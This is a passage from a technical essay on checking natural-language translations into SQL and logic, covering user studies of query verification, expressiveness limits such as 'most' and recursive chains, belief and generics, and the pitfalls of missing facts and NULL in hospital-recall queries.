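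When GPT-5.4 repaired the same queries without human help, 90–100% of its repairs returned the right rows. The participants probably did worse partly because they gave the model so little information. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor the schema. From the code alone, a model can explain what a query does but can't determine whether it does what the user wanted. Some participants deliberately left information out because they wanted a hint rather than a solution.

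These queries were unusually hard, and the participants had only 20 minutes for each. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) used 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark, which were more ordinary, and 20 participants who all knew SQL. Ten wrote their queries by hand. The other ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o drafted SQL that they could read and edit before running. The tool's users were 31% faster but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote by hand. The gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it comes from one session in which the tool kept timing out.

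Of the 65 wrong answers from the tool's users, 34 came from queries that ran without an error and returned a plausible result. For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. Whichever method participants used, their positive remarks while they worked did not reliably predict whether their answers were right.

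GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes. But these participants could all read SQL, and the officer can't, so the officer would need another way to see what the query does.

### What each way of showing a query reveals

| What the user sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| The SQL code | Almost any, to a fluent reader with time | Almost all, to anyone else |
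| A paraphrase in one sentence | The wrong subject, or a missing condition | Duplicates, limits and special cases |
| A step-by-step explanation | A wrong column, or a condition that is too broad | The combined effect of steps that each look right |
| The result on the real data | Empty results and absurd numbers | Plausible wrong numbers |
| Results on small invented databases | The differences that the examples test | Errors that all the candidate parses share |

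A paraphrase, which seems the most natural choice, can repeat the mistake it should reveal. Suppose a model interprets "named Adam" as having "Adam" anywhere in the name, and writes a query that searches for that. If the user asks the same model to explain the query, it may well answer that the query counts the authors named Adam. The user sees that this matches the original question and approves the query.

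An explanation generated by fixed rules avoids this problem, since it depends only on the code. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called STEPS that splits a query into clauses, puts them in the order in which the database executes them, and translates each one with a table of phrases. `SELECT` becomes "Return", and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". For the query about authors, one step would say that the name has to contain "Adam", so the user might notice that the query would also match Douglas Adams. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it in English, and the system changes only that part of the query.

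In a test with 24 people, ten of whom had never used or heard of SQL, participants had ten minutes for eight tasks. They got 5.7 right on average with STEPS, 3.5 with an older tool that offered drop-down menus, and 1.7 with one that asked yes-or-no questions. Beginners did about as well as experts. But 14% of the tasks completed with STEPS were still wrong, and the researchers did not compare STEPS with a paraphrase written by a language model, which is what most people would get today.

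Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, had less encouraging results. They gave 26 people incorrect queries from three models to repair, either by editing the SQL directly or with the help of a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a chatbot. Participants repaired 53% to 60% of the queries with each method, and the differences were not significant. Half of the participants found the step-by-step explanation the most useful, and novices used it far more often than experts did. Most said it helped them find errors, but half said it didn't help them make repairs, because its menus could replace a part of a query but not add or remove one. STEPS lets users add and remove steps, which may explain part of its better result. Its participants also started from their own questions, and some of the first queries may already have been right.

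Another approach links the words of the sentence to parts of the formula. For a requirement about two grants, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) displays the words "do not hold at the same time" next to `!(g0 & g1)`, where `!` means "not" and `&` means "and". The user can correct one pair without changing the rest. This looks useful for finding a condition that the translation left out. But Cosler and colleagues asked experts only to supply difficult sentences, so they did not measure whether users notice wrong pairs.

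### The tendency to approve

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) studied the same problem with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, such as the rule that a robot must always avoid one area and must reach another before a deadline. Their 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification for one team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it.

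The participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, so they had a bias towards approval. Whether they saw a formula, an indented English version or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were also especially overconfident. All participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

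This task was harder than the officer's, because the participants had to foresee every way the game could go. Still, a bias towards approval is dangerous in anyone who checks queries, because checking is useful only when it catches a wrong query.

### Asking about a tiny database

People often understand a query better through a concrete example. In the study by Sullivan and colleagues, 13 of the 16 participants made up inputs and traced what the query would do with them, and one built a small invented dataset and ran the faulty query on it. A system can create examples for the user by finding a small database on which two candidate parses give different answers, then asking the user which answer is right.

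This database separates the two readings of "a recalled supplier", under recall now and under recall when it shipped:

```
recall:    supplier a, since 3 May, still in force
delivery:  supplier a to hospital 2, on 10 April
outbreak:  hospital 2, now
```

The system asks, "In this invented case, should the answer be yes or no?" The answer is "yes" under the first reading but "no" under the second, because the delivery came before the recall. The officer can answer without reading any SQL or even knowing that the question had two readings.

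People make mistakes, so the system should not discard a reading after a single answer. Suppose the two readings start with their earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the officer picks the answer that fits the intended reading 85% of the time. If the officer says "no", Bayes' theorem gives the second reading a weight of

(0.3 × 0.85) / (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 0.71

Another "no" on a different example of the same kind would raise this to about 0.93, if the officer's mistakes are independent.

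One example cannot distinguish every pair of queries. The near miss, which allows the delivery and the outbreak to be at different hospitals, also returns "yes" on this database. A second example distinguishes the two queries. In it, supplier a has been under recall since 3 May and delivered to hospital 1 on 10 April, and the only outbreak is at hospital 2.

| Candidate parse | First case | Second case |
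|---|---|---|
| Under recall now, and delivered to the hospital with the outbreak | Yes | No |
| Under recall at delivery, and delivered to the hospital with the outbreak | No | No |
| The near miss | Yes | Yes |

The officer's two answers together identify the query. If the officer answers "it depends on which batch was faulty", that is also useful, because it means none of the three queries is what the officer wants.

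Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, automated the search for such cases. Their program measures uncertainty about the right query as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the weight of each candidate. The expected information gain of a database is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it. For the officer's two readings, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. An answer about the first case would remove about 0.33 bits if the officer is right 85% of the time, and all 0.88 if the officer is always right. An answer about a database on which both readings return "yes" would remove nothing. The program generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and deletes rows until it is small enough for a person to understand.

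One of their examples is a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. The error is hard to spot by reading the code. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student has both.

Eleven students with no experience of SQL answered questions of this kind about 240 requests from the Spider benchmark. The databases had about eight rows on average. Individual answers were right 72% of the time. Combining the answers of two or three people per request identified the right query in 75% of cases, compared with 59% for the parser's own first choice. The parser used Codex, a very old model, so a current system's first choice would be right more often and people's answers would improve on it less. An officer working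 alone would also have no one else's answers to offset a mistake.

The method can only choose among the queries the parser proposes. In this study, those included the right query for 88% of the requests. Some requests had no right query. One was for the recording company that was founded earliest, but the database only gave the years in which orchestras were founded. The interface had no option for "not enough information", so people could only report the problem in a comment.

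*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) shows users the whole range of candidate queries. The interface groups a model's queries by the results they return, displays the groups as a map, and asks the yes-or-no question expected to narrow the choice most. Twelve people completed 84.4% of the tasks and discovered readings they had not thought of, but some did not find the reading they had started with. All twelve knew at least some SQL, and the questions refer to pieces of SQL code, so the officer would probably find them harder to answer than a question about an invented delivery.

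### Experts and misstated problems

Specialists also approve queries that don't match the question. To score the students' work, Zhong and colleagues rechecked the reference queries that database experts had written for the 240 requests, and corrected 61 of them. One request asked for each singer's name and number of concerts, but the expert's query left out singers who had given none. The experts' success rate was therefore 75%, the same as for the students who could not read SQL. This doesn't mean that the students were as skilled, because the experts worked without a parser's suggestions and the makers of Spider preferred short queries.

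The same thing can happen in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof completely but cannot check that the formal statement is the one people care about. Take the Erdős–Straus conjecture, from 1948. For every whole number n from 2 upwards, it states, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

Suppose someone types this into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and declares all the letters to be natural numbers. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. A problem that resisted mathematicians for decades then takes three lines:

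| n | 4/n, rounded down | Choice of x, y, z | Sum of the rounded fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 |

Lean would correctly accept this proof, because it is valid for the statement as typed. The formula looks exactly like the conjecture, so a mathematician reading quickly could easily miss the problem, and a paraphrase in words would probably sound right too. Checking a single case, such as n = 5, reveals the problem. The proof chooses 2, 2 and 2, but 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 equals 3/2, not 4/5.

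### What automated checks leave to a person

Because people miss so many mismatches, researchers have tried to automate the comparison of sentence and formula. One method is back-translation, in which a language model describes the formula in words and a model then compares the description with the original sentence. The Monty system in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* compares them clause by clause in both directions to detect both missing and added conditions, and gives a perfect match a score of 1.

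One of its examples is a rule for a program that inserts an element at a given position, or index, in a list. If the list has that position, the new element must be there afterwards. One candidate formula did not allow for inserting at the end of the list. Its description contained "less than the list size", and the comparison gave it a low score of 0.525. Another candidate crashed whenever the inserted element was null, a special value meaning "nothing". Its description said that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which fits the sentence perfectly, so it scored 1, and the fault appeared only when the formula was run on test inputs.

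Monty therefore combines the score with tests. With a fairly small language model, this raised its accuracy from 75% to 91.6% on one set of rules and from 64% to 85% on another. If two plausible formulas remain, Monty asks the user about a case on which they differ, such as inserting null. In the experiments, a program that knew the right formula answered in place of a user, so the results don't include mistakes a real person would make at this step.

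Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, translated formulas for 64 safety requirements of a dialysis machine into English and back, and a solver proved that all 64 pairs of formulas were equivalent. This is a good test of whether the English description preserves the formula, but it starts from the formula, not the original requirement. If the formula misstates the requirement and the model describes the formula accurately, the round trip will return the same wrong formula and count as a success.

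Their second test starts from the original sentence. The model translates each requirement five times, and the solver searches for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. One requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C for the dialysis fluid. Some translations included both limits, some excluded both, and some included only the upper one, so the solver returned 33 °C and 40 °C as the temperatures on which they disagreed. The test found disagreements for 12 of the 64 requirements. It would miss any reading that the model never produces.

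The language model then rewrites each disputed requirement until all five translations agree, which worked for all 12. But agreement only shows that the new wording is clear. If the engineers meant to exclude 33 °C and the model's wording includes it, later checks against that wording will still pass. Hall and Eiers therefore give the final text to a person for review.

*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) describes a system for particle physics that also leaves the decision to a person. One model traces how the generated code calculates each requested quantity, and another lists possible mismatches and hidden assumptions. For the officer, such a list might include the fact that the query counts a supplier as recalled even if the recall began after the delivery. The officer still has to decide whether that is a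 mistake, but can do so without reading the SQL.

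## Sentences that formal query languages cannot express or express badly

Checking a query helps only if some formal query matches what the officer meant, and some English sentences have no usable match. The query language may be provably unable to express the meaning, or able to express it only with features that make reasoning slow or impossible. Linguists may also disagree about what would make the sentence true, which leaves nothing definite to translate.

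### "Most", "one another" and "any chain"

First-order logic can handle small numbers. If x and y stand for suppliers, "At least two suppliers ship late" becomes:

∃x∃y (Late(x) ∧ Late(y) ∧ x ≠ y)

Larger numbers need much longer formulas, because every pair of objects needs its own ≠ condition. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, estimate that "There are a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way Galaxy" would take about 10²² conditions. That formula exists, although nobody could write it down, whereas no formula can express "Most suppliers ship late".

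Barwise and Cooper (1981), in *Generalized quantifiers and natural language*, were among the first to treat words such as "most" as relations between two sets. On the usual definition, "Most A are B" is true if

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|

which means that more of the As are B than are not.

First-order logic can't express "Most suppliers ship late." A formula with three quantifiers, for example, can't distinguish a world with four late suppliers and three punctual ones from a world with three late and four punctual, if the suppliers differ in no other way. The quantifiers can pick out at most three suppliers, one after another, and each supplier picked in one world has a match in the other, because both worlds contain at least three of each kind. The formula is therefore true in both worlds or false in both, but most suppliers ship late only in the first. The same argument applies to any number of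 quantifiers. For a thousand, it takes 1,001 suppliers of one kind and 1,000 of the other.

Adding a quantifier that means "for most things" to a logic does not let it express "most suppliers ship late". "For most things x, if x is a supplier, x ships late" is true of a database with 1,000 hospitals and ten punctual suppliers, because the conditional is true of anything that is not a supplier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), no formula can define "most suppliers" from "most things". The logic needs a quantifier that takes the noun and the verb phrase as separate inputs.

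SQL avoids the problem because it can count:

```sql
SELECT (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM supplier WHERE late)
     > (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM supplier WHERE NOT late);
```

Counting doesn't help with "Some critics admire only one another", a well-known example from the logicians Peter Geach and David Kaplan. It means that there is a group of critics who admire nobody outside the group and who don't admire themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* gives a version by the philosopher W. V. Quine, which in the notation used here is:

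∃S (∃u u∈S ∧ ∀u (u∈S → Critic(u)) ∧ ∀u∀v ((u∈S ∧ Admires(u,v)) → (v∈S ∧ u≠v)))

S stands for a set of critics, but the quantifiers of first-order logic range only over individuals. Thirty critics can form more than a billion different sets.

Kaplan proved that no first-order formula is equivalent to "Some critics admire only one another." His proof, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Plural Quantification*, replaces the critics with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reinterprets "u admires v" as "u is 0, or u is v + 1". Then 0 admires everything, including itself, so it can't belong to a group whose members admire only one another. Every other number admires the one before it, so a group that contains 5 must also contain 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The sentence is therefore false of the ordinary numbers. However, there are other structures that satisfy exactly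 the same first-order formulas but contain extra "numbers" from which nobody can count down to 0. The sentence is true of those structures, so it can't be equivalent to a first-order formula.

Queries that quantify over sets can take a lot of computation. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) builds on a theorem that a logic with "there is a set or relation such that" can define exactly the problems in NP. These are problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. One of them is "Can we divide the hospitals into three groups so that no two in the same group share a supplier?" The sentence about critics is easier to evaluate. A program can list all the critics who don't admire themselves, cross off anyone who admires someone not on the list, and repeat until nothing changes. If anybody is left, the sentence is true. A programmer can spot this shortcut,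 but a general query engine might search through the sets.

The officer is more likely to ask whether goods from supplier a could have reached hospital 2 "through any chain of suppliers". A query can join the delivery table to itself once to find chains of two deliveries and twice to find chains of three, but each such query only covers chains up to a fixed length. First-order queries can't express chains of unlimited length. *The Power of the Depth of Iteration in Defining Relations by Induction* (2015) traces this observation to Aho and Ullman in 1979.

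Libkin's *Expressive Power of SQL* shows that a query without recursion can't determine whether goods from one company reach another through a chain of deliveries of any length, even if the query can count, sum and average. For example, c and d might be two companies in a very long line where each delivers only to the next, far from each other and from both ends. The query can examine only companies within a fixed number of deliveries of c and d, and within that distance the two look the same. It therefore can't distinguish the pair (c, d) from the pair (d, c), although goods flow only from c to d. The proof assumes that a query can't compare names by their order, such as alphabetically. When Libkin wrote, a proof without that assumption would have required solving deep open problems in complexity theory. For first-order logic without counting, Senellart and Gnatenko have a computer-checked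 proof that also covers ordered data.

SQL has had recursion since 1999, according to *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries (Full Version)* (2025). The officer's question becomes:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE chain(sender, receiver) AS (
  SELECT sender, receiver FROM delivered
  UNION
  SELECT c.sender, d.receiver
  FROM chain AS c JOIN delivered AS d ON d.sender = c.receiver
)
SELECT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM chain
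  WHERE sender = 'a' AND receiver = 'hospital 2'
);
```

The query starts with the direct deliveries and adds one step at a time until it finds no new pairs. `UNION` removes pairs the query has already found. With `UNION ALL`, which keeps them, the query could run forever if two companies deliver to each other. Database systems also differ in whether they can calculate a total or maximum during the recursion or only afterwards. Newer languages for graph data handle chains directly. *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (2024) shows that their core versions, unlike recursive SQL, can't test whether the length of a chain is a power of two, but a hospital is unlikely to need that test.

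Recursive queries also give a single answer where a first-order definition allows several. *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (Doyle and Patil, 1991) defines a person as at risk of infection if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk. Suppose two uninfected people are in contact only with each other. The definition holds if both are at risk, since each is then in contact with someone at risk, but it also holds if neither is. A recursive query returns neither, because it starts from the infected people and adds their contacts, then the contacts of those people, and so on.

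### What Ann believes

Suppose Ann, who runs the hospital's stores, has read that the company Medix is under recall but doesn't know that Medix also trades as Northline. In first-order logic, two names for the same thing are interchangeable in every formula, so "Medix is under recall" and "Medix is Northline" together imply that Northline is under recall. The same substitution inside "Ann believes that Medix is under recall" would falsely imply that Ann believes Northline is under recall. An officer investigating why Ann accepted a Northline delivery might then accuse her of ignoring a warning.

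The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed one solution in 1962. Ann believes a statement if it is true in every possible world that is compatible with her beliefs:

∀w (Compatible(ann,w) → Recalled(medix(w),w))

Here medix(w) is the company named "Medix" in world w. In some worlds that Ann hasn't ruled out, Medix and Northline are different companies and only Medix is under recall, so the false conclusion doesn't follow.

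This treatment implies that Ann believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, including theorems she has never heard of. It also produces a very large number of possible belief states. The seven facts in the supplier example give 128 possible worlds, and Ann's beliefs about those facts correspond to the set of worlds she hasn't ruled out. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ non-empty sets of these worlds. If Ann's beliefs are unknown, a world model would have to spread its probability over all these sets, unless it used simplifying assumptions. Beliefs about other people's beliefs would add more possibilities.

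The alternative is quotation, which stores the belief as a piece of text in a table:

```
belief('Ann', 'Medix is under recall')
```

The engine can't replace a name inside the quotation marks, and it needs no extra worlds, but it also can't reason with the quoted text. If Ann believes "Medix is under recall and hospital 2 has an outbreak", the engine can't infer that she believes Medix is under recall until someone writes a rule for splitting quoted sentences into their parts. Each new rule brings back some of the computation that reasoning requires. Levesque and Brachman mention such encodings of sentences and call what the encodings preserve "still fairly mysterious".

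Quotation suits reports of what people said, such as the "source S said X" records in the plan for Scientist AI, because a speaker did use particular words. Beliefs are less closely tied to words. The officer might ask, "Does Ann believe that a recalled supplier shipped to hospital 2?", which has two readings:

Believes(ann, ∃x (Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,2)))

∃x (Recalled(x) ∧ Believes(ann, Shipped(x,2)))

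On the first reading, Ann thinks that the supplier was under recall. On the second, she thinks that a certain company shipped to hospital 2, and that company is in fact under recall, whether or not she knows it. Only the first suggests that she did anything wrong. Simple quotation can't express the second, because an x inside quotation marks is only a letter, with no connection to the quantifier outside.

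A hospital can often avoid these problems by asking a simpler question. If the officer only needs to know who opened which recall notice before accepting a delivery, an ordinary table of readers, notices and dates is enough.

### Sentences whose meaning is in dispute

"This drug causes drowsiness" is a generic sentence, which states a general pattern without a word such as "all" or "most". Westerståhl, in *Generalized Quantifiers*, suggests that plural nouns without such a word can be treated roughly as if they began with "all" or "some", as in "Firemen wear helmets" and "Firemen are available". Neither reading works well for the drug sentence, because one alert patient would make it false under "all" and one drowsy patient would be enough to make it true under "some".

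No fixed percentage of cases determines whether a generic sentence is true. Most people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", though few mosquitoes do, and would reject "Books are paperbacks" even if most books were. Some linguists therefore analyse generics in terms of what is normal, while others compare the group with alternatives. A query for "The drug makes patients drowsy" could check whether drowsiness is normal among patients on the drug, or whether it is more common among them than among patients on a placebo. If 150 of 1,000 patients on the drug became drowsy in an invented trial, compared with 50 of 1,000 on a placebo, the comparison would support the sentence even though most patients on the drug did not become drowsy.

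| Reading | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some | Did any patient on the drug become drowsy? | Yes |
| Most | Did more than half of them become drowsy? | No, 15% did |
| Comparison | Did more become drowsy than on the placebo? | Yes, 15% against 5% |
| Normality | Did every normal patient on the drug become drowsy? | Depends on who counts as normal |

A world model with this data could give the sentence a probability close to 0 or 1, depending on the reading. The comparison seems to fit a sentence with "causes" best, but a nurse deciding whether a patient can drive home probably needs the 15% figure. The normality reading requires rules that hold unless there is a reason for an exception. Levesque and Brachman note that such rules made reasoning even harder in the best formal accounts of the time.

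"Has the supplier stopped shipping late?" has a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted, which is that the supplier used to ship late. The obvious translation is:

LateBefore(a) ∧ ¬LateNow(a)

If supplier a has always been punctual, this formula is false and the system answers "no". The officer will take that to mean the supplier still ships late. Bertrand Russell analysed a similar sentence, "The present king of France is bald", as false when there is no king. P. F. Strawson objected that in that case the question of its truth doesn't arise.

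The disagreement also affects probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier used to ship late and, if it did, a 60% chance that it has stopped. The formula has a probability of 0.06, but someone who takes the earlier lateness for granted would expect 0.6. A well-designed system would check the presupposition with a separate query and tell the officer that the supplier was probably never late.

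"Why" questions don't specify what form the answer should take. "Why did hospital 2 have an outbreak?" may be a request for what set it off, or for what distinguishes hospital 2 from hospital 1, which had the same gloves but no outbreak. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that "why" questions always involve a contrast, which the speaker often leaves unstated. One could translate the hospital question as "Which earlier events were such that, without them, there would have been no outbreak?" Answering this requires a causal model, because a table of events doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Even with a perfect model, the list would include the admission of the first patient and the construction of the hospital, so someone would still have to decide which causes were relevant.

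| Construction | Example | Obstacle | A language that can carry it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most" | Most suppliers ship late | No first-order formula exists | SQL with counting | Little on a database, but proofs become harder |
| Groups | Some critics admire only one another | No first-order formula exists | Second-order logic, which quantifies over sets | A search that may grow exponentially |
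| Chains | Goods reached hospital 2 through any chain of suppliers | No first-order formula exists | SQL with recursion | More computation and a risk of endless loops |
| Belief | Ann believes that Medix is under recall | Needs costly machinery | Logic with possible worlds, or quotation | Vast numbers of belief states, or text the engine can't reason with |
| Generics | This drug causes drowsiness | Disputed meaning | SQL, after someone picks a reading | The user may have meant another reading |
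| Presupposition | Has the supplier stopped shipping late? | Disputed meaning | Two separate queries | The translator has to notice the presupposition |
| "Why" | Why did hospital 2 have an outbreak? | Disputed meaning | A causal model and a stated contrast | Someone has to build the model and choose the contrast |

### Expressiveness and tractable reasoning

Levesque and Brachman argue that putting all these features into one language would make it unusable for a system that has to give correct answers in a reasonable time. No algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it follows from a set of others. If the statements have no quantifiers, an algorithm exists, but computer scientists believe that none can be fast in every case.

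Answering a query is difficult largely when the language lets people leave facts unspecified. A formula can state that supplier a or supplier b sent the gloves without specifying which, and an engine may then have to work through both cases. Twenty independent statements like this produce about a million combinations. An ordinary table can't record such an "or", so a query over it only has to look up and count rows.

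Levesque and Brachman's main example is a small language for describing types of things. Its basic version can describe "a company whose customers are all insured". An added operator narrows the relation, as in "a company whose customers *with a subsidiary* are all insured". The problem is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For the basic version, they found a method whose running time grows with the square of the descriptions' length. With the added operator, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether one formula built from "and", "or" and "not" follows from another.

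The engine may have to consider two cases even when the descriptions contain no "or". Suppose each of a company's customers is insured if it has a subsidiary, and also if all its subsidiaries are insured. Then every customer is insured. A customer with a subsidiary meets the first condition, and a customer without one meets the second because it has no uninsured subsidiary.

Keeping everything in English doesn't avoid the trade-off. Levesque and Brachman point out that the same limits apply to any language at least as expressive as first-order logic. A language model that responds to every free-text question within a minute must therefore get some answers wrong or leave some questions open. Stopping a theorem prover after a minute has a similar drawback, since "unknown" may mean only that the prover ran out of time.

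They recommend choosing a restricted language that suits the task, and note that several such languages had proved useful in practice. SQL is the obvious success. Joins, counting and recursion will probably cover most of what the officer wants to ask about recalls and deliveries.

Doyle and Patil disagree, partly because of their experience with NIKL, one of these restricted systems. NIKL had no "or", so it could not define a "legally employable person", who must be of employable age and either a citizen or a legal immigrant. It also had no "not", so it could not define essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure with none of the known causes. Users had to enter such concepts as undefined labels, which the system couldn't relate to other concepts, or write their own workarounds, which brought back the computation that the restriction was supposed to avoid. Doyle and Patil also reject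 the worst case as a measure, because a difficult construction need not slow the system down if people use it sparingly, and some answers are worth waiting for.

Their objection is strong against languages as weak as NIKL, but SQL has both "or" and "not", although "not" raises problems of its own when data are missing. Their medical example also shows that a narrow domain is not enough to make a restricted language safe. It matters more whether the designers can predict which concepts people will use. They probably can for a hospital that only tracks deliveries, but they can't for one that investigates a new disease.

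Text-to-SQL benchmarks don't show how often the query language can't express real questions, because they normally include only questions that have a reference query. LUNAR's demonstration doesn't show this either, because it excluded comparisons. A hospital could get a better estimate by collecting questions from its staff before anyone tells them what the system can do, then counting how many can be written as a query that the person who asked would accept.

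## Missing facts and negation in query answering

"Which hospitals received nothing from a recalled supplier?" is easy to write in SQL, but the answer depends on what a missing record means. Suppose the officer's database contains:

```
hospitals: 1, 2, 3
recalled:  a
shipped:   (a, 1)  (b, 2)
```

Hospital 1 clearly doesn't belong in the answer. Hospital 2 does if supplier b is not under recall and supplier a never shipped there, but the only evidence for either condition is that nobody recorded the opposite. Hospital 3 has no deliveries on record, either because it bought nothing or perhaps because it never sent in its delivery notes. A missing record can hide a dangerous delivery when the officer asks what happened, and it can put an exposed hospital on a list of safe ones when the officer asks who received nothing.

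### If it isn't recorded, it's false

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named and defined the closed-world assumption, the rule that an unrecorded fact is treated as false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that the flight doesn't serve that route. The airline could record every route that each flight does not serve, but such negative facts usually far outnumber the positive ones. Under the open-world assumption, an unrecorded fact is unknown. Reiter's example is a database of four teachers, two of whom have no record of teaching student B. The open-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" is an empty list, because either of those two might teach B.

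If the database also contains general rules, the closed-world assumption makes every simple fact false unless the database implies it. This can produce a contradiction. For example, "Supplier a or supplier b is under recall" implies neither Recalled(a) nor Recalled(b), so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are facts and rules that each have at most one positive conclusion.

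A program can apply the same idea while it searches for a proof. Under negation as failure, which Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, analysed, an engine may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Here is a small example in Prolog style:

```prolog
clear(X) :- supplier(X), not(recalled(X)).
supplier(b).
recalled(a).
```

The first line means that X is clear if X is a supplier and is not under recall. To find out whether b is clear, the engine reasons as follows:

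1. `clear(b)` requires `supplier(b)`, which is on record, and `not(recalled(b))`.
2. The engine tries to prove `recalled(b)`. The only recall on record is for a, so the attempt fails.
3. The engine infers `not(recalled(b))`, and therefore `clear(b)`.

If someone now adds the fact `recalled(b)`, the attempt in step 2 succeeds and the engine no longer concludes that b is clear. This can't happen in first-order logic, where adding premises never invalidates a proof.

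Clark reconciled the two by treating the recorded facts as a complete definition. The recall list becomes ∀x (Recalled(x) ↔ x = a), where ↔ means "if and only if". In ordinary logic, this definition and the statement that a and b are different companies together imply ¬Recalled(b). Adding the recall of b replaces the definition with a new one, so some of the old conclusions no longer follow.

Negation as failure is slightly weaker than the closed-world assumption because a proof attempt may never end. Suppose the only information about trade is the rule "x trades with y if y trades with x". An engine that tries to prove that a trades with b will loop forever instead of failing, so it can't infer that they don't trade. The closed-world assumption makes "a trades with b" false because no proof of it exists.

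### One blank entry

SQL treats a fact as false if no row records it, but uses `NULL` to mark a missing value within a row. Comparing anything with `NULL` gives a third truth value, unknown. "Not unknown" is also unknown, "false or unknown" is unknown, and "true or unknown" is true. A `WHERE` clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true.

The officer's question in SQL might be:

```sql
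SELECT hospital FROM hospitals
WHERE hospital NOT IN (
  SELECT s.hospital
  FROM shipped AS s JOIN recalled AS r ON r.supplier = s.supplier
);
```

With the rows above, it returns hospitals 2 and 3. Now suppose a clerk enters another delivery from supplier a but leaves the hospital blank, which adds the row `(a, NULL)`. The inner query then returns 1 and `NULL`, and the condition for hospital 2 becomes:

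```
2 NOT IN (1, NULL)
= NOT (2 = 1 OR 2 = NULL)
= NOT (false OR unknown)
= unknown
```

Hospital 3 drops out for the same reason, so the query returns no rows. The officer would conclude that every hospital received something from a recalled supplier, although recalled suppliers made only two deliveries and there are three hospitals.

A translator could just as well have written the query with `NOT EXISTS`:

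```sql
SELECT h.hospital FROM hospitals AS h
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1
  FROM shipped AS s JOIN recalled AS r ON r.supplier = s.supplier
  WHERE s.hospital = h.hospital
);
```

This version still returns hospitals 2 and 3. Comparing `NULL` with 2 does not return true, so the inner query finds no delivery to hospital 2. Yet one of these hospitals may well have received the goods.

### Answers that hold however the blanks are filled

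To decide which result is right, database researchers use certain answers, which are the answers that are true in every completion of the data. A completion replaces each blank with an actual value. The example has three:

| The blank stands for | Hospitals that received nothing |
|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Hospital 2 | 3 |
| Hospital 3 | 2 |

No hospital is in all three rows, so there are no certain answers, and the empty result of the `NOT IN` query is correct in this sense. However, "at least one hospital received nothing" is true in every completion. If the officer checked this by putting the `NOT IN` query inside `EXISTS`, the result would wrongly be false.

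Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, show that a single missing value can make SQL both omit correct answers and return wrong ones. They consider a wrong answer worse than an omitted one, "an outright lie as opposed to hiding some of the truth", and they are surely right in the case of a list of safe hospitals.

SQL doesn't compute certain answers because doing so can take too long. Twenty blanks with ten possible hospitals each have 10²⁰ completions. One completion in which an answer fails is enough to rule it out, but finding that completion may require a huge search. For some queries with negation the problem is coNP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast in every case. Queries without negation are much easier, because an engine can treat each blank as an ordinary value and get exactly the certain answers.

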